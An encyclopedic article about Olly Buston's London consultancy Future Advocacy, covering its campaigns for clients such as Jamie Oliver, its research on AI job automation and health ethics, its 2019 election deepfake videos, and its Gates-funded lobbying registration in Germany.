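# Future Advocacy: Olly Buston's think tank and campaign consultancy, from its founding to 2026

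## The founding of Future Advocacy and how it earned its money

Future Advocacy is a London company that runs campaigns for charities, international bodies and well-known individuals. It has also published policy research, most prominently on artificial intelligence (AI). Olly Buston, a former Europe director of the anti-poverty campaign ONE, founded the company in the mid-2010s and still runs it.

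In its early years, Future Advocacy was a "think tank and consultancy", according to *Olly Buston*, its founder's December 2016 author page at Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. A think tank publishes policy research to influence government and public debate. An advocacy consultancy plans and runs campaigns, and handles dealings with government, for paying clients such as charities, companies or individuals.

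Future Advocacy's research and campaigning can also be divided into commissioned work, which a client asked and paid for, and own-initiative work, which the firm chose itself and issued in its own name. This division doesn't match the one between think tank and consultancy, because clients commission research too. In a company profile on the jobs site PolitJobs, Future Advocacy lists "research clients" separately from its other clients: the National Health Service (NHS), the Open Data Institute, the medical research foundation Wellcome Trust, the Pathways for Prosperity Commission (co-chaired by Melinda Gates), and the World Wide Web Foundation. A report with the firm's name on the cover could therefore be of either kind, and a reader has to look for the funder to find out which.

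### Buston's career before the firm

Before Future Advocacy, Buston worked in campaigning for two decades, at a political party, a large charity and two international movements. The Labour Party issued an official biography of him when it appointed him to its senior staff in 2012, and LabourList's *Labour's New "Executive Board" and new roles for senior staffers* (2012) reprinted it. According to the biography, he got his first break at Labour's old headquarters on Walworth Road in London, then worked as a policy adviser at Haringey Council and as a parliamentary officer and senior advocacy officer at Oxfam. It gives no dates for these jobs.

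Buston led Oxfam International's global education campaign from Washington, according to *Olly Buston*, a speaker biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The one firm date from that period is 8 April 2003, when Oxfam published a briefing paper under his name, *Education for all* (Buston, 2003). The paper concerned a promise World Bank member countries had made the year before to give more and better-coordinated aid to any country with a credible plan to get its children into school. Mozambique had almost doubled enrolment in a decade, and 1.6 million more children were in class in Tanzania after its government made basic education free, but Oxfam argued that the donors' response was inadequate. Finance and development ministers were due in Washington that week, and Buston reminded them that 115 million children were still out of school. Future Advocacy later sold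 similar work, research written to influence a particular decision.

From 2005 to 2011 Buston was European director of what Labour's biography calls "ONE/DATA". The double name reflects a merger. According to the World Economic Forum's *Jamie C. Drummond*, Drummond co-founded the campaign group DATA in 2002 and ONE in 2004, and the two combined in 2008. Buston's later biographies give him seven years there, which is right if both 2005 and 2011 are counted. They also call him a "key architect" of Make Poverty History, the British coalition that pressed for aid, debt relief and fairer trade in 2005, while Labour's biography says only that he "helped build" it.

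In March 2012 Buston became Labour's Executive Director for Members and Supporters. LabourList's *Labour's new Executive Directors* (2012) described him as ONE's European director, but ONE had already named his successor, Adrian Lovett, in an announcement covered by Devex, a news site on international aid. Left Futures (2012), a left-wing Labour blog, described the Labour job as covering member recruitment and relations with trade unions, socialist societies, young people and students. In March 2013 the party's general secretary, Iain McNicol, told staff by email that Buston was leaving for "an exciting new challenge elsewhere". The email, published in LabourList's *Labour Party's Executive Director for Members moves on* (2013), credited him with a return to growth in membership and big improvements in social media and online fundraising. Farewell emails tend to be generous, but this one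 shows that he had experience of recruiting supporters and raising money online, which a campaign consultancy could sell.

The new challenge was probably Walk Free, an anti-slavery movement since renamed Freedom United. Labour's 2012 biography of Buston does not include it, and the movement dates only from 2012, according to Global Citizen, an anti-poverty campaign group, so his time there came after Labour. He is variously described in his biographies as its director, "a Director" and its "movement leader". None gives the month he left, which would help date the firm, because leaving Walk Free would have been the natural moment to set up on his own.

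### When the firm began

Future Advocacy Ltd was incorporated on 1 December 2016, according to Companies House, the British register of companies, which classes its business as public relations and communications. The firm was already working by then and had published its first AI report, *An Intelligent Future?*, that autumn.

The Jamie Oliver account points to an earlier start. According to *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, a speaker biography that the National Farmers' Union published for a 2022 farming conference, Buston had led on policy and government relations for the celebrity chef for seven years, which would put the start in 2015. But the biography describes him as "also" the chief executive of Future Advocacy, so he may have begun as Oliver's personal adviser and brought the account into the firm later.

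The best available estimate is therefore that Future Advocacy started between 2015, the date of the Oliver work, and autumn 2016, the date of the first report in the firm's own name. A start in 2014 would fit the gap after Labour, but no evidence supports it, and no known earlier company would settle the question. FemTech Health's directory entry, *Future Advocacy AI Hubs*, wrongly dates the firm's start to 2003, the year of Buston's Oxfam paper.

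Unlike the many British think tanks that are charities, Future Advocacy Ltd is a private limited company, so its owners may take a profit.

### What clients bought, and what the firm gave away

An older profile on the company database Motherbase lists the services Future Advocacy offered. They included advocacy strategy, which means working out who has the power to grant a client's demand and what might persuade them, and government relations, which means direct contact with officials and politicians. The firm also offered research and policy writing, and training for clients' staff in lobbying, campaigning and media work. Another service on the list, "Applying AI to social change", was unusual for a firm of its size and came out of its research. The PolitJobs profile adds the management of clients' communications and social media.

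These services all rest on the idea that clients have assets they don't know how to use to influence a government. In its profile on FemTech Health, the firm describes its work as "transforming the assets its clients have, into the power they need". An asset might be a famous founder, a large membership or a body of evidence.

The early clients outside AI fit the description well. That same profile mentions current projects on education, HIV and nutrition. These were probably for three clients listed on PolitJobs: Theirworld, the children's charity of Sarah Brown, wife of the former Labour prime minister Gordon Brown; the Elton John AIDS Foundation; and the Jamie Oliver Group. The firm doesn't say which client each project was for. All three clients had a well-known person attached, and Buston knew this kind of work from leading an education campaign at Oxfam and spending years at ONE, which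 campaigned on AIDS in Africa.

The firm also published free reports, which it used to promote its services. On its Ticket Tailor events page, Future Advocacy tells prospective customers about its AI research, the press attention it won with its own AI campaign, and Buston's appearances before parliamentary committees. Publishing brought the firm to the attention of potential clients, and it could use the research skills it built on one report in the next commission.

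It is harder to establish whether client fees supported the free research in turn. FemTech Health gives the firm's size as ten employees or fewer, so the same people very likely did client work and wrote own-initiative reports, and client income could have paid their salaries. This is a reasonable guess, but no known source shows money from a named client, or from fees in general, going into the think tank's work. The directory online.pr describes a later unit, the Future Advocacy Lab, as an internal think tank whose reports inform client work, but that description doesn't show who paid for the reports.

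### The Jamie Oliver account

Jamie Oliver's #AdEnough campaign against junk food advertising is the clearest example of what the consultancy side was for. Oliver had campaigned on children's food for years before he launched #AdEnough on 16 April 2018 with a manifesto addressed to the government. The timing was very good, and probably deliberate. Sustain (2018), an alliance of food and farming groups, explained that day that the government's Childhood Obesity Plan was almost two years old, a tax on sugary drinks had just come in, and campaigners expected a second "chapter" of the plan that might close the gaps in the first.

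The central demand was a 9pm watershed, which would keep junk food advertisements off television until most children are in bed. Jamie Oliver also asked for protection from the same advertisements online and on public transport. Supporters posted photographs of themselves covering their eyes, joking that British children had no other way to block the adverts. Richard Branson and Mark Hamill joined in, and the trade magazine The Grocer judged that Oliver was creating a stir of a kind "traditional health campaigners and politicians could only dream" of. The campaign also worked with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Obesity, an informal cross-party group at Westminster, according to the European Association for the Study of Obesity's *#AdEnough*.

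This matched the asset-into-power model almost exactly, with a chef's following as the asset. Future Advocacy's exact role is less clear. According to his NFU biography, Buston led on policy and government relations, and #AdEnough was among the campaigns he worked on. That role would ordinarily include drafting demands and dealing with Parliament, but there is no public account of who wrote the manifesto or brought in the all-party group, and the biography reads as if Buston supplied it himself.

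The government's national restrictions on television and online advertising took effect in January 2026, nearly eight years after the launch. Food Foundation's *'World leading' junk food advertising ban still allowing businesses to target children* welcomed them as a landmark but said corporate lobbying had weakened and delayed them. The restrictions exempt outdoor advertising and brand advertising, which promotes a company without showing a particular product. Oliver got most of what he had demanded in 2018 on television and online advertising, but not on posters. He was still calling for action on billboards in *The Public Unites To Demand A Commercial Break*, published by Bite Back, the youth food charity he founded, which is on Future Advocacy's client list.

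Nobody can say whether the ban would have come later, or in a weaker form, without the campaign. Jean Adams, a public health researcher in Cambridge, pointed out within days of the launch that Oliver was joining many other groups that had already called for the watershed. According to Adams and The Grocer, he added fame and many supporters. Future Advocacy helped him use both, so it can claim some credit for the campaign's success.

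The evidence on #SaveOurStandards is much thinner, as only the NFU biography connects Buston with it. The campaign asked the government to uphold British food standards in its post-Brexit trade deals, so that cheaper imports made to lower standards would not undercut them. Ministers refused to write a general ban on such imports into law and kept the decision for themselves, but campaigners won scrutiny of new deals. Under the Agriculture Act 2020, ministers must report to Parliament, before a new trade agreement goes forward for ratification, on whether it is consistent with maintaining existing protections.

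### Paid campaigning and independent research

A firm that earns its money from campaign fees has a conflict of interest when it also publishes research. The client picks the question, and a firm hoping for another contract has a reason to soften findings that hurt the client's cause, even if nobody asks it to. Its reports may still be correct, but readers can't treat them as disinterested, which the label "think tank" encourages them to do.

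The objection is weaker for #AdEnough, because the campaign's claim that advertising affects what children eat did not depend on Future Advocacy's word. Adams found "ample evidence" for it without relying on the firm. The worry is greater when the main evidence for a proposal is the firm's own report, paid for by a client with a stake in that proposal.

Future Advocacy calls itself "non-partisan" in *Future Advocacy*, its profile on the charity jobs site Idealist. That is a fair thing to stress given Buston's year at Labour, but the term concerns party politics and doesn't cover the influence of clients. The organisation's published client lists are more useful, because they at least let a reader see who might have an interest.

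British law adds little to them. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists deals with consultants who approach ministers and permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head departments) on behalf of clients. Transparency International UK's *Post legislative review of Part 1 of the Lobbying Act 2014* (2025) criticises this scope as far too narrow, because effective lobbying often starts early in a policy's development and with MPs and other civil servants. Work with an all-party group, of the kind #AdEnough involved, can go unrecorded in the British register.

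Germany requires more disclosure than Britain. Those who try to influence its parliament or government must disclose their aims, staff and funding in a lobby register kept by the Bundestag. Future Advocacy's first entry, Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2022), shows who was funding it and for which cause. Together for Girls, an American charity, was funding it to support the Brave Movement, which campaigns to end sexual violence against children. The United Nations was paying it to argue for more spending on data collection in low-income countries, in partnership with the World Bank and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. This answers the charge of hidden interests better than the disclosures British law would have required. But the entry doesn't show who had the final say over the content of commissioned research, which is the harder part of the objection.

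The firm's position had shifted by June 2026. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists it as a consultancy, but the firm declared there that it acted solely in its own interest, took no instructions from clients and did no lobbying. It also reported a Gates Foundation grant of more than €3 million for a project to show that development aid serves Germany's strategic interests. The funder had therefore agreed to pay for a conclusion as well as a subject, although a grant can leave its recipient freer than a commission does.

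## Research and campaigns on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

Olly Buston's earlier work as a campaigner had little to do with artificial intelligence. In a December 2016 article for Board Agenda, he wrote that he thought the subject was urgent because AI might change the world more than the industrial revolution had, and faster. He was sure that driverless vehicles would displace many professional drivers, and expected most call-centre jobs to disappear once the software was good enough. He wrote that about a million people in Britain worked in call centres, in areas that industrial decline had already hit.

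These are reasons for governments to act, but the article doesn't explain why a small campaign consultancy should work on AI. Buston probably saw a familiar problem in it. He wrote about AI mainly as a question of who would gain and who would lose, much as he had written about aid. He also thought most people had yet to feel its effects, so a campaigner who started early could hope to shape the debate.

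### The first report

Buston wrote *An Intelligent Future?*, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, dates it to 22 October 2016. No client or funder is known, so Future Advocacy probably produced it on its own initiative.

Buston's main request in the report was for the government to commission detailed research into which jobs were most at risk, broken down by industry, place, age and sex. He wanted ministers to then prepare a strategy for the people affected, with retraining, job creation, and financial and psychological support. Alongside science and mathematics, he wanted schools to teach creativity and interpersonal skills, which he expected to be the hardest for machines to copy.

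In Board Agenda, Buston illustrated concerns about privacy and accountability with software that American courts used to predict reoffending. It wrongly flagged black people far more often than white people, and intellectual property law shielded it from inspection. He called for a "New Deal On Data" between citizens, business and government, but gave few details. The report also had a section on military AI, and according to Stop Killer Robots' *An intelligent future?*, half of the people in its British poll supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

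The long-term risk that machines will outstrip human intelligence and escape control can't have been a main theme, since neither Buston's article nor the Stop Killer Robots summary mentions it. The firm's view changed little over the next few years. Fenech and Buston (2020), in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, saw "no sign of anything approaching artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had taken a similar view in *AI in the UK* (2018), which discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

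### Jobs at risk, constituency by constituency

In October 2017, a year after asking the government for research on jobs, Future Advocacy published some itself. *The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies* estimated how many jobs in each parliamentary seat in England, Scotland and Wales were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. The firm seems to have done this work on its own initiative too, since no known source names a client. Matthew Fenech, who led its AI project, very probably worked on the report, because a footnote in a later edition cites a message from the House of Commons Library to "MF" in September 2017. Fenech had spent ten years as an NHS doctor, specialising in hormones and diabetes. In MDDUS's *Dr Robot will see you now* (2018), an interview for young doctors, he said he had left partly because he had too little time to talk to patients.

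The method needs only two sets of numbers, as Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020), in *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*, explained when they updated the study. The Office for National Statistics counts the employees in each industry in each constituency. The accountancy firm PwC had estimated in March 2017 what share of each industry's jobs was at high risk. For every constituency, the firm then calculated:

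jobs at high risk = the sum, over all industries, of (employees in the industry × the industry's risk rate)

The estimate for Heywood and Middleton, near Manchester, shows how the calculation works. The update lists 6,000 jobs there in transport, 5,000 in manufacturing and 3,500 in retail, and PwC put the share of jobs at high risk in those industries at 56.4%, 46.4% and 44%. That makes about 3,380 transport jobs at high risk, 2,320 in manufacturing and 1,540 in retail, or half of the jobs in the three industries together. Lower rates in other industries, such as 8.5% in education, bring the figure for the whole constituency down to 39%.

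The most exposed seat in the 2017 report was Hayes and Harlington in west London, held by Labour's shadow chancellor, John McDonnell. Of its 92,150 employees, 36,170 (39.3%) were in jobs at high risk. A press report archived by News Sniffer attributed this to warehousing at Heathrow airport. Edinburgh South had the lowest figure, 21.8%, and the national figure was 30%. Former industrial areas in the Midlands and the North of England were also highly exposed.

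These estimates depend on the assumption that an industry carries the same risk everywhere. Each retail job adds 0.44 of a job to the total, whether it is on a till in Wrexham or in a supermarket's head office. Pick and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and gave Japan as an example. Its mix of industries is fairly close to Britain's, with more manufacturing, yet PwC put only 21% of Japanese jobs at high risk against 30% of British ones, partly because Japanese retail workers spend more of their time on management. That difference of nine percentage points is more than half the gap between Edinburgh South and Hayes and Harlington. Work within an industry presumably varies less between two British towns than between Britain and Japan, so the broad pattern could well be right, but the exact ranking is much less reliable. Crawley came second with 37.8%, according to IFLScience, and a small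 difference in what its transport workers do could have put it first.

The map may also have understated regional inequality. Left Foot Forward's *Here's how automation will take up to 40 per cent of UK* put the risk at 46% for jobs that need only GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16, and around 12% for people with degrees. In Heywood and Middleton, 20% of people have a degree, compared with 52% in Kensington. If graduates also do the safer jobs within each industry, a calculation based only on industries will make poor areas seem safer than they are and rich areas seem more exposed than they are.

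The estimates also count people where they work. Many of Heathrow's workers live outside Hayes and Harlington, so the 39.3% figure does not measure the share of McDonnell's constituents at risk. The data left out farming and many self-employed people, and the study made no detailed estimate of the new jobs that AI might create.

"High risk" also does not mean that a job will disappear. PwC (2018) pointed out that costs, laws and the habits of organisations could prevent automation that was technically possible. Some press coverage missed this distinction. In north Wales, *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming* (2017) said robots and computers "will" perform up to 37% of local jobs by 2030. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* applied roughly the lowest constituency figure to the whole country. It also said the study covered all 650 seats, although the study had no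 data for the 18 in Northern Ireland.

The estimate is best read as a forecast from before generative AI, which writes text and makes images. More recent British analysis nearly reverses its pattern of risk. IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024) found back-office and entry-level work most exposed, and the polling company Focaldata now sees the main threat in white-collar jobs and expects manual skills to resist automation longest. The Greater London Authority (2026) measured exposure by occupation, which avoids treating everyone in an industry alike.

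### What the constituency report achieved

The report was clever campaigning because its figures for each seat gave every MP and local newspaper a reason to look, which a national figure of 30% would not have done. Future Advocacy also commissioned a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 people, which found that 2% were very worried about a machine replacing them and another 5% were fairly worried. In *AI and jobs*, an AI for Good article for a United Nations summit on AI, the firm added that 28% were worried about jobs in their local area. Buston complained that no party had "a remotely adequate strategy" for AI.

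The firm's proposals had grown since 2016. Besides research, retraining and education, it now wanted governments to study new ways of taxing and sharing the wealth from automation. This could include trials of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The press covered the report, but its effect on policy is hard to establish. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies*, Future Advocacy presented its Welsh figures in April 2018 at an event that PwC hosted with the Commissioner, the employers' group CBI and Universities Wales. The analysis reached officials and employers, though no decision is known to have followed. It used PwC's own risk rates, so PwC's support was not an independent endorsement.

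The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report that same week. Like Future Advocacy, the committee wanted the government to invest heavily in skills, and it expected retraining to become a lifelong necessity, though retraining was a common recommendation. Its report includes a chart of how worried people are that AI will replace their job, which is close to the question in the YouGov poll. The data may well come from that poll, but similar wording doesn't prove it. No particular recommendation can be traced to Buston's own appearances before parliamentary committees, because Future Advocacy doesn't name the committees or give dates.

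### Health research for the Wellcome Trust

The firm's work on health lasted longer. In September 2017 Fenech told the Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, that patients would probably agree to share their data for AI research but "they need to be asked!" Future Advocacy was then seeking funding for a project on what patients would accept. In April 2018 it published *Ethical, Social, and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Health* for the Wellcome Trust, written by Fenech as lead author with N. Strukelj and Buston.

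If this was the project Fenech had in mind, the firm brought its own question to Wellcome. That would make the work more independent than most commissioned research. Wellcome still had an interest in the subject, since it funds medical research, much of which needs patients' data.

The team interviewed clinicians, technologists and ethicists, ran focus groups with patients, and presented ten sets of questions in its report rather than a list of demands. Some covered familiar matters such as data sharing and regulation. Harder ones included whether a hospital should use every insight an algorithm can produce, even when a patient would prefer not to know they are likely to fall ill, and what the NHS owes taxpayers when a company builds a product from their records. The team also asked whether patients should have a right to refuse AI in their care altogether.

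In a poll for the project, about 45% of respondents agreed that AI should help diagnose disease, but only 17% wanted it to take on other tasks that doctors and nurses do, such as breaking bad news, and 63% opposed this. Fenech himself had once written in a blog that robots would make better doctors than people, but by 2018, he told MDDUS, he saw no sign of them matching a compassionate human being.

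Other organisations used Future Advocacy's *Ethical, Social, and Political challenges of artificial intelligence in health*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research* listed it in May 2018 beside work by the House of Lords and the Royal Society. Researchers working for Japan's health ministry translated its questions and printed them in their own report. This reuse is better evidence of influence than a newspaper story, because specialists found the questions worth reprinting, but it does not show that the report changed any rules.

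The firm came closest to changing policy in October 2019, when NHSX, the government unit then in charge of NHS technology, issued practical guidance on a code of conduct for companies that make data-driven health technology. The Department of Health had published the code a year earlier, and developers understood what it expected of them but wanted to know how to comply. According to Fenech and Buston, Future Advocacy contributed the material on the code's seventh principle, which covers openness and the safe introduction of algorithms into existing services. It referred developers to existing tools, including a method from the Alan Turing Institute for working out whom a product affects, and the Open Data Institute's "Data Ethics Canvas", a free worksheet on how an organisation collects and uses data. The Open Data Institute is on the firm's list of research clients, although little money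 can have been at stake in the recommendation because the worksheet is free.

The account of the NHSX work comes from two people who worked at the firm, but it is specific and appeared in a scientific journal. Life Science Integrates' speaker biography of Matthew Fenech goes further and credits him with leading the design of the toolkit. By the time the guidance came out, he had left for Ada Health, a medical AI company. He started there on 1 September 2019 and declared the job in the journal article.

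The same article admitted that one of the team's forecasts had been wrong. In 2018 the team had worried that new AI watchdogs would clash with the established health regulators, but no such clash had happened. The article also took firmer positions than the original report. It opposed a blanket rule that every medical algorithm must be fully explainable, and favoured asking for deeper explanations where the risks were higher. But it called for strict enforcement of one requirement, that patients always know when an algorithm is helping to make a decision about them. The Lords committee had proposed only a voluntary scheme for telling consumers about significant decisions.

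Much less is known about Future Advocacy's work for two other research clients, the World Wide Web Foundation and the Pathways for Prosperity Commission. Future Advocacy says it produced AI research for the foundation but gives no title. Fenech's biography mentions reports on the risks and opportunities of new technology in low- and middle-income countries. The subject would suit either client, but the biography does not name the client.

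### The election deepfakes

By late 2019 Areeq Chowdhury was Future Advocacy's "Head of Think Tank". His best-known project there was a campaign stunt using deepfakes, which are videos or recordings made with AI that show real people saying or doing things they did not. On 12 November 2019, a month before the general election, the firm released two. In one, the Conservative prime minister, Boris Johnson, endorsed the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, for prime minister, and in the other Corbyn endorsed Johnson.

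Chowdhury's team had worked on the videos for six months with the artist Bill Posters, according to the Big Issue. Posters had already made deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg and Kim Kardashian. Impressionists recorded the speeches, and software altered existing footage of the two politicians to fit the new words, a technique Dazed called video dialogue replacement. In his press release for the videos, *'Deep Fakes' of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), Posters thanked the company CannyAI and the impressionist Darren Altman but named no funder.

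Johnson's video opened like an ordinary campaign speech about a country divided over Brexit. Digital Trends reported that he endorsed his opponent after about 20 seconds. Corbyn praised Johnson as a prime minister who worked "for the many, not the few", Labour's slogan. Each figure then admitted to being a fake and warned viewers about the technology. The firm tweeted the first video with the words "Boris Johnson has a message for you" and an election hashtag, without indicating that the video was fake.

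The number of people who watched is hard to estimate. The best evidence is the wide press coverage. Posters listed the BBC, CNN, The Sun, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph, among others, and the BBC journalist Catrin Nye had followed the production for the *Victoria Derbyshire* programme. Future Advocacy later boasted that it "broke the internet", but published no viewing figures with the claim.

Some of the reaction was hostile. Computer Weekly's *Deepfake it until you make it* argued that the makers were fuelling the threat they wanted to highlight. The Telegraph's copy of the Corbyn video was by then the fifth result on YouTube for a search on the two men's names. Chowdhury had argued in the press release that politicians had ignored "endless warnings" and left the problem to technology companies, so the firm would use "shock and humour" to educate the public and pressure lawmakers. The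 Lords committee had given one such warning in its 2018 report, which opened with an imaginary day in which an MP has to defend herself over a video that may be fake.

The risk of anyone being fooled was probably small, because the endorsements were absurd, the confession followed quickly, and the Telegraph's headline included the word "deepfake". Someone could have removed the confession and shared the rest, but no known report describes a voter who was fooled.

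A stunt that teaches voters to doubt what they see may add to the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest politician gains when he can disown a real video because people know that any video might be fake. Future Advocacy itself warned of this. Chowdhury called it the big threat and admitted to the Big Issue that he didn't know the answer. This subtler harm is harder to dismiss, and his case for shock and humour doesn't address it.

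The Canary also criticised the videos, calling them "shallowfakes", a cruder kind of fake, and finding the Corbyn impression comically bad. The label is fair for the voice, which was a human impression, but AI had altered the pictures. On the day of release, Prospect (2019) made the more serious complaint that the campaign directed attention to politicians and elections while deepfakes were already hurting women, whose faces people were editing into pornography.

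The firm had said it would use the videos to collect the public's ideas for new policies. No list of those ideas is known, nor is any resulting change in the law.

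## The agency since 2020 and who pays for it

In 2016 Future Advocacy was a "think tank and consultancy" that worked on "some of the greatest challenges faced by humanity", according to Buston's ITU biography. When the NFU introduced him to farmers in 2022, it described the firm as an "advocacy, campaigning, and communications agency" that supported other people working on such challenges. The later description no longer mentioned a think tank or suggested that the firm had its own ideas to promote.

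The change seems to have come in steps. An undated profile on Motherbase, probably written between those two, describes the firm as a "consultancy and think tank", putting the paid work first. Since then the firm has mostly called itself an agency, such as a "non-partisan advocacy agency" on Idealist, but it went back to "consultancy" when it sold tickets for a training course in 2025.

These labels exaggerate how much the business changed, because Future Advocacy had sold campaigns from the start and still offers research. It did, however, stop doing self-initiated work, and no known example dates from after 2020.

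### What happened to the AI team

The AI team began to shrink before the pandemic. Matthew Fenech, who had led the health research, had left by September 2019. Areeq Chowdhury, the head of the think tank, ran the deepfake project that autumn and co-wrote the 2020 update to the constituency study with two others. That update is the last known dated AI report in the firm's name.

Future Advocacy doesn't appear to have announced or explained the end of the work. Its job adverts from late 2024 onwards mention directors for advocacy and communications, digital campaigns, the Brussels office and Germany, but no head of think tank or of AI research. The adverts can't show when the research posts ended.

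In a December 2024 job advert, Future Advocacy named the NHS as a research client without giving a date. This probably referred to the guidance for developers that NHSX issued in October 2019. In Ticket Tailor's *Training*, the page for the firm's 2025 course, Future Advocacy described its output for the NHS and others as "research and toolkits", and Fenech's biography uses the word "toolkit" for the NHSX guidance. If the advert did mean that guidance, the NHS work predates 2020 and does not show that the firm's AI research continued afterwards.

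Any explanation for the change is conjecture. Covid-19 dominated health policy in 2020, and the firm's research clients in that field may have had little time for the ethics of AI. The pandemic can't explain Fenech's departure, which came months earlier. Money may also have been a factor, since the constituency studies had no known sponsor and Buston could easily have dropped them once paid campaigns took up everyone's time. A firm this small could also have lost its research programme because the one or two people who ran it left.

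### Clients in the 2022 register entry

The best evidence of who paid the agency after 2020 is its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, which it joined on 2 July 2022. Its two clients at the time were Together for Girls, which it worked for on the Brave Movement, and the United Nations, which it worked for on the campaign on data in low-income countries. Neither project was about AI, and both were similar to Buston's earlier work at Oxfam and ONE.

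The firm gave no amounts and stated that it had not yet completed a financial year, although it was incorporated in 2016. It also made some plain mistakes. The Bundestag's copy of the entry lists Buston as the authorised representative of both clients, which would make him an official spokesman for the United Nations. The firm reported between one and ten employees in lobbying, but none who lobbied directly. The Bundestag later marked the entry as not updated. Nothing in the entry suggests an attempt to hide anything, but whoever filled in the form had trouble with it, and the later entries may contain similar mistakes.

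### Money from the Gates Foundation

Future Advocacy registered again, under a new number, on 1 September 2025. This time it named no clients and only one funder, the Gates Foundation, Bill Gates's philanthropic organisation. It reported its 2024 figures in an entry from the Bundestag (2025) and its 2025 figures the following June, in the Bundestag's *Future Advocacy Ltd* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 |
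|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation funding | €3,250,001 to €3,260,000 | €3,360,001 to €3,370,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €0 | €20,001 to €30,000 |
| Lobbying staff (full-time equivalent) | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If each figure covers a separate year, the foundation gave about €6.6 million over two years. The lobbying the firm declared for 2025 came to less than 1% of that year's funding.

The money almost certainly pays for the Strategic Communications and Advocacy Lab (SCAL), since the purpose in the register matches the firm's account of that project. In its December 2024 advert, Future Advocacy sought a director to open a German office and play a leading part in the Lab. The goal was to "shift dominant narratives" about official development assistance (government aid to poorer countries) and to "create political space for more government action". The contract ran to the end of 2027, which may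 be how long the firm expected the funding to last.

The first search probably failed, because the firm advertised again five months later. Future Advocacy's *Germany Director (Strategic Communications)* (2025) raised the salary from €80,000–110,000 to €90,000–120,000, made the job permanent and described the project as still in its "early stages". Future Advocacy therefore reported more than €3 million for 2024 before it had a director for the German work. It may have received the money in advance, or spent part of it on preparation and outside partners.

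The foundation also paid at least one partner directly. According to the Gates Foundation's *More in Common* (2024), the foundation committed $701,633 in November 2024 to More in Common, which researches public opinion and social division, to work with the Lab for 14 months. The two were to test new ways of campaigning for development and share what they learned. More in Common can presumably find out which arguments persuade which Germans, and Future Advocacy can then put those arguments to journalists and politicians.

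Future Advocacy's *Senior Consultant* (2025), an advert dated 23 October, was for a media specialist in Berlin to do the media half of that job. According to the fuller version on PolitJobs, the consultant would write opinion articles, pitch to reporters and run a "newsroom" that picked up breaking stories.

The firm's description of the Lab had also become milder. It no longer mentioned "political space" for government action, and said instead that the Lab worked with partners to raise awareness of why reducing poverty and improving health in poor countries mattered. Future Advocacy had joined the register seven weeks earlier and may have become more careful with its words, or it may have seen less need to mention governments in an advert for a media job.

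The case the foundation is paying for appeals mainly to German self-interest. In the register, Future Advocacy lists global security, less displacement and migration, and the prevention of pandemics among the benefits of aid. Buston's 2003 paper for Oxfam focused instead on children out of school. An appeal to self-interest may persuade voters who are unmoved by the moral case, but people who support aid as a way to reduce migration have a good reason to stop supporting it if migration doesn't fall.

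The project can also be criticised as undemocratic, because a very rich American foundation is paying a British company to change how Germans think about their own public spending, and few groups that would rather spend the money at home can match €3 million a year. In the project's defence, a public register lists the funder's name, the sum and the purpose, and the German parliament still sets the budget. The disclosure is valuable, although it came only after the money for 2024. Future Advocacy reported no lobbying that year, so it may not have had to register sooner.

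### Two oddities in the later entries

In both entries, Future Advocacy lists commercial activity as its only main source of finance. If this is literally true, the firm must have earned more in fees than it received from the Gates Foundation, which means over €3.36 million in 2025. That is hard to believe of a company with a small staff.

The most likely explanation is that Future Advocacy confused the categories. It listed the Gates money under grants from public bodies and named the United States as the foreign state concerned, although the Gates Foundation is private. It entered nothing under gifts. Someone unsure where to enter a private foundation's grant could easily have described the company's finances by its usual business, selling services.

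But the Gates Foundation may have paid for the work under a contract, and the firm could then fairly treat the money as business income. No grant to Future Advocacy is known from the foundation's published records, so the amount and purpose are known only from the firm, and the full period of the funding is unknown. The foundation's *Committed grants* database leaves out what it calls direct charitable contracts, and a contract of that kind would explain both the gap and the "commercial activity". However, such a contract would fit badly with the firm's declaration that it lobbies only in its own interest and on nobody's instructions. The firm attached its 2025 accounts to the register entry, and how they treat the Gates money should help to settle the matter.

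In both entries, Future Advocacy also wrote that it does no lobbying and doesn't work on specific legislation. Yet it had joined a lobby register, and it wrote in the same entries that it approaches decision-makers by email, by telephone, in personal conversations and at events, which is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word.

The firm seems to use the word in a narrower sense, to mean attempts to pass, change or stop a particular law. It listed no laws it wanted to change, so the statement may well be true in that sense. The German register also covers attempts at influence that involve no bill. American tax law probably explains why the firm stressed the point, because it penalises private foundations for funding attempts to influence legislation but lets them fund broader campaigning. Future Advocacy repeated the disclaimer in its description of the Gates project.

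The €30,000 the firm declared for lobbying is less convincing. If that includes pay for the declared 0.70 of a post, it equals about €43,000 a year for full-time work. This seems low, because the firm offered its media consultant in Berlin at least €50,000, and one of its two named lobbyists was its chief executive. It may have left out salaries or overestimated the hours. Even if the true cost were three times as high, lobbying would still be a small part of the project, and most of the money would go on media work, research and partners.

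### The firm in 2026

Future Advocacy is still in business. Companies House's *Future Advocacy Ltd* listed it as active in 2024, and the firm updated its German entry on 29 June 2026. It has offices in London, Brussels and Berlin, according to its profile with Engaging Networks, which makes campaigning and fundraising software for charities and has accredited three of the firm's staff. The Berlin office is the newest. The media consultant there was to work from home at first, but by January 2026 Future Advocacy was advertising for a digital campaigner who could spend two days a week in any of the three offices.

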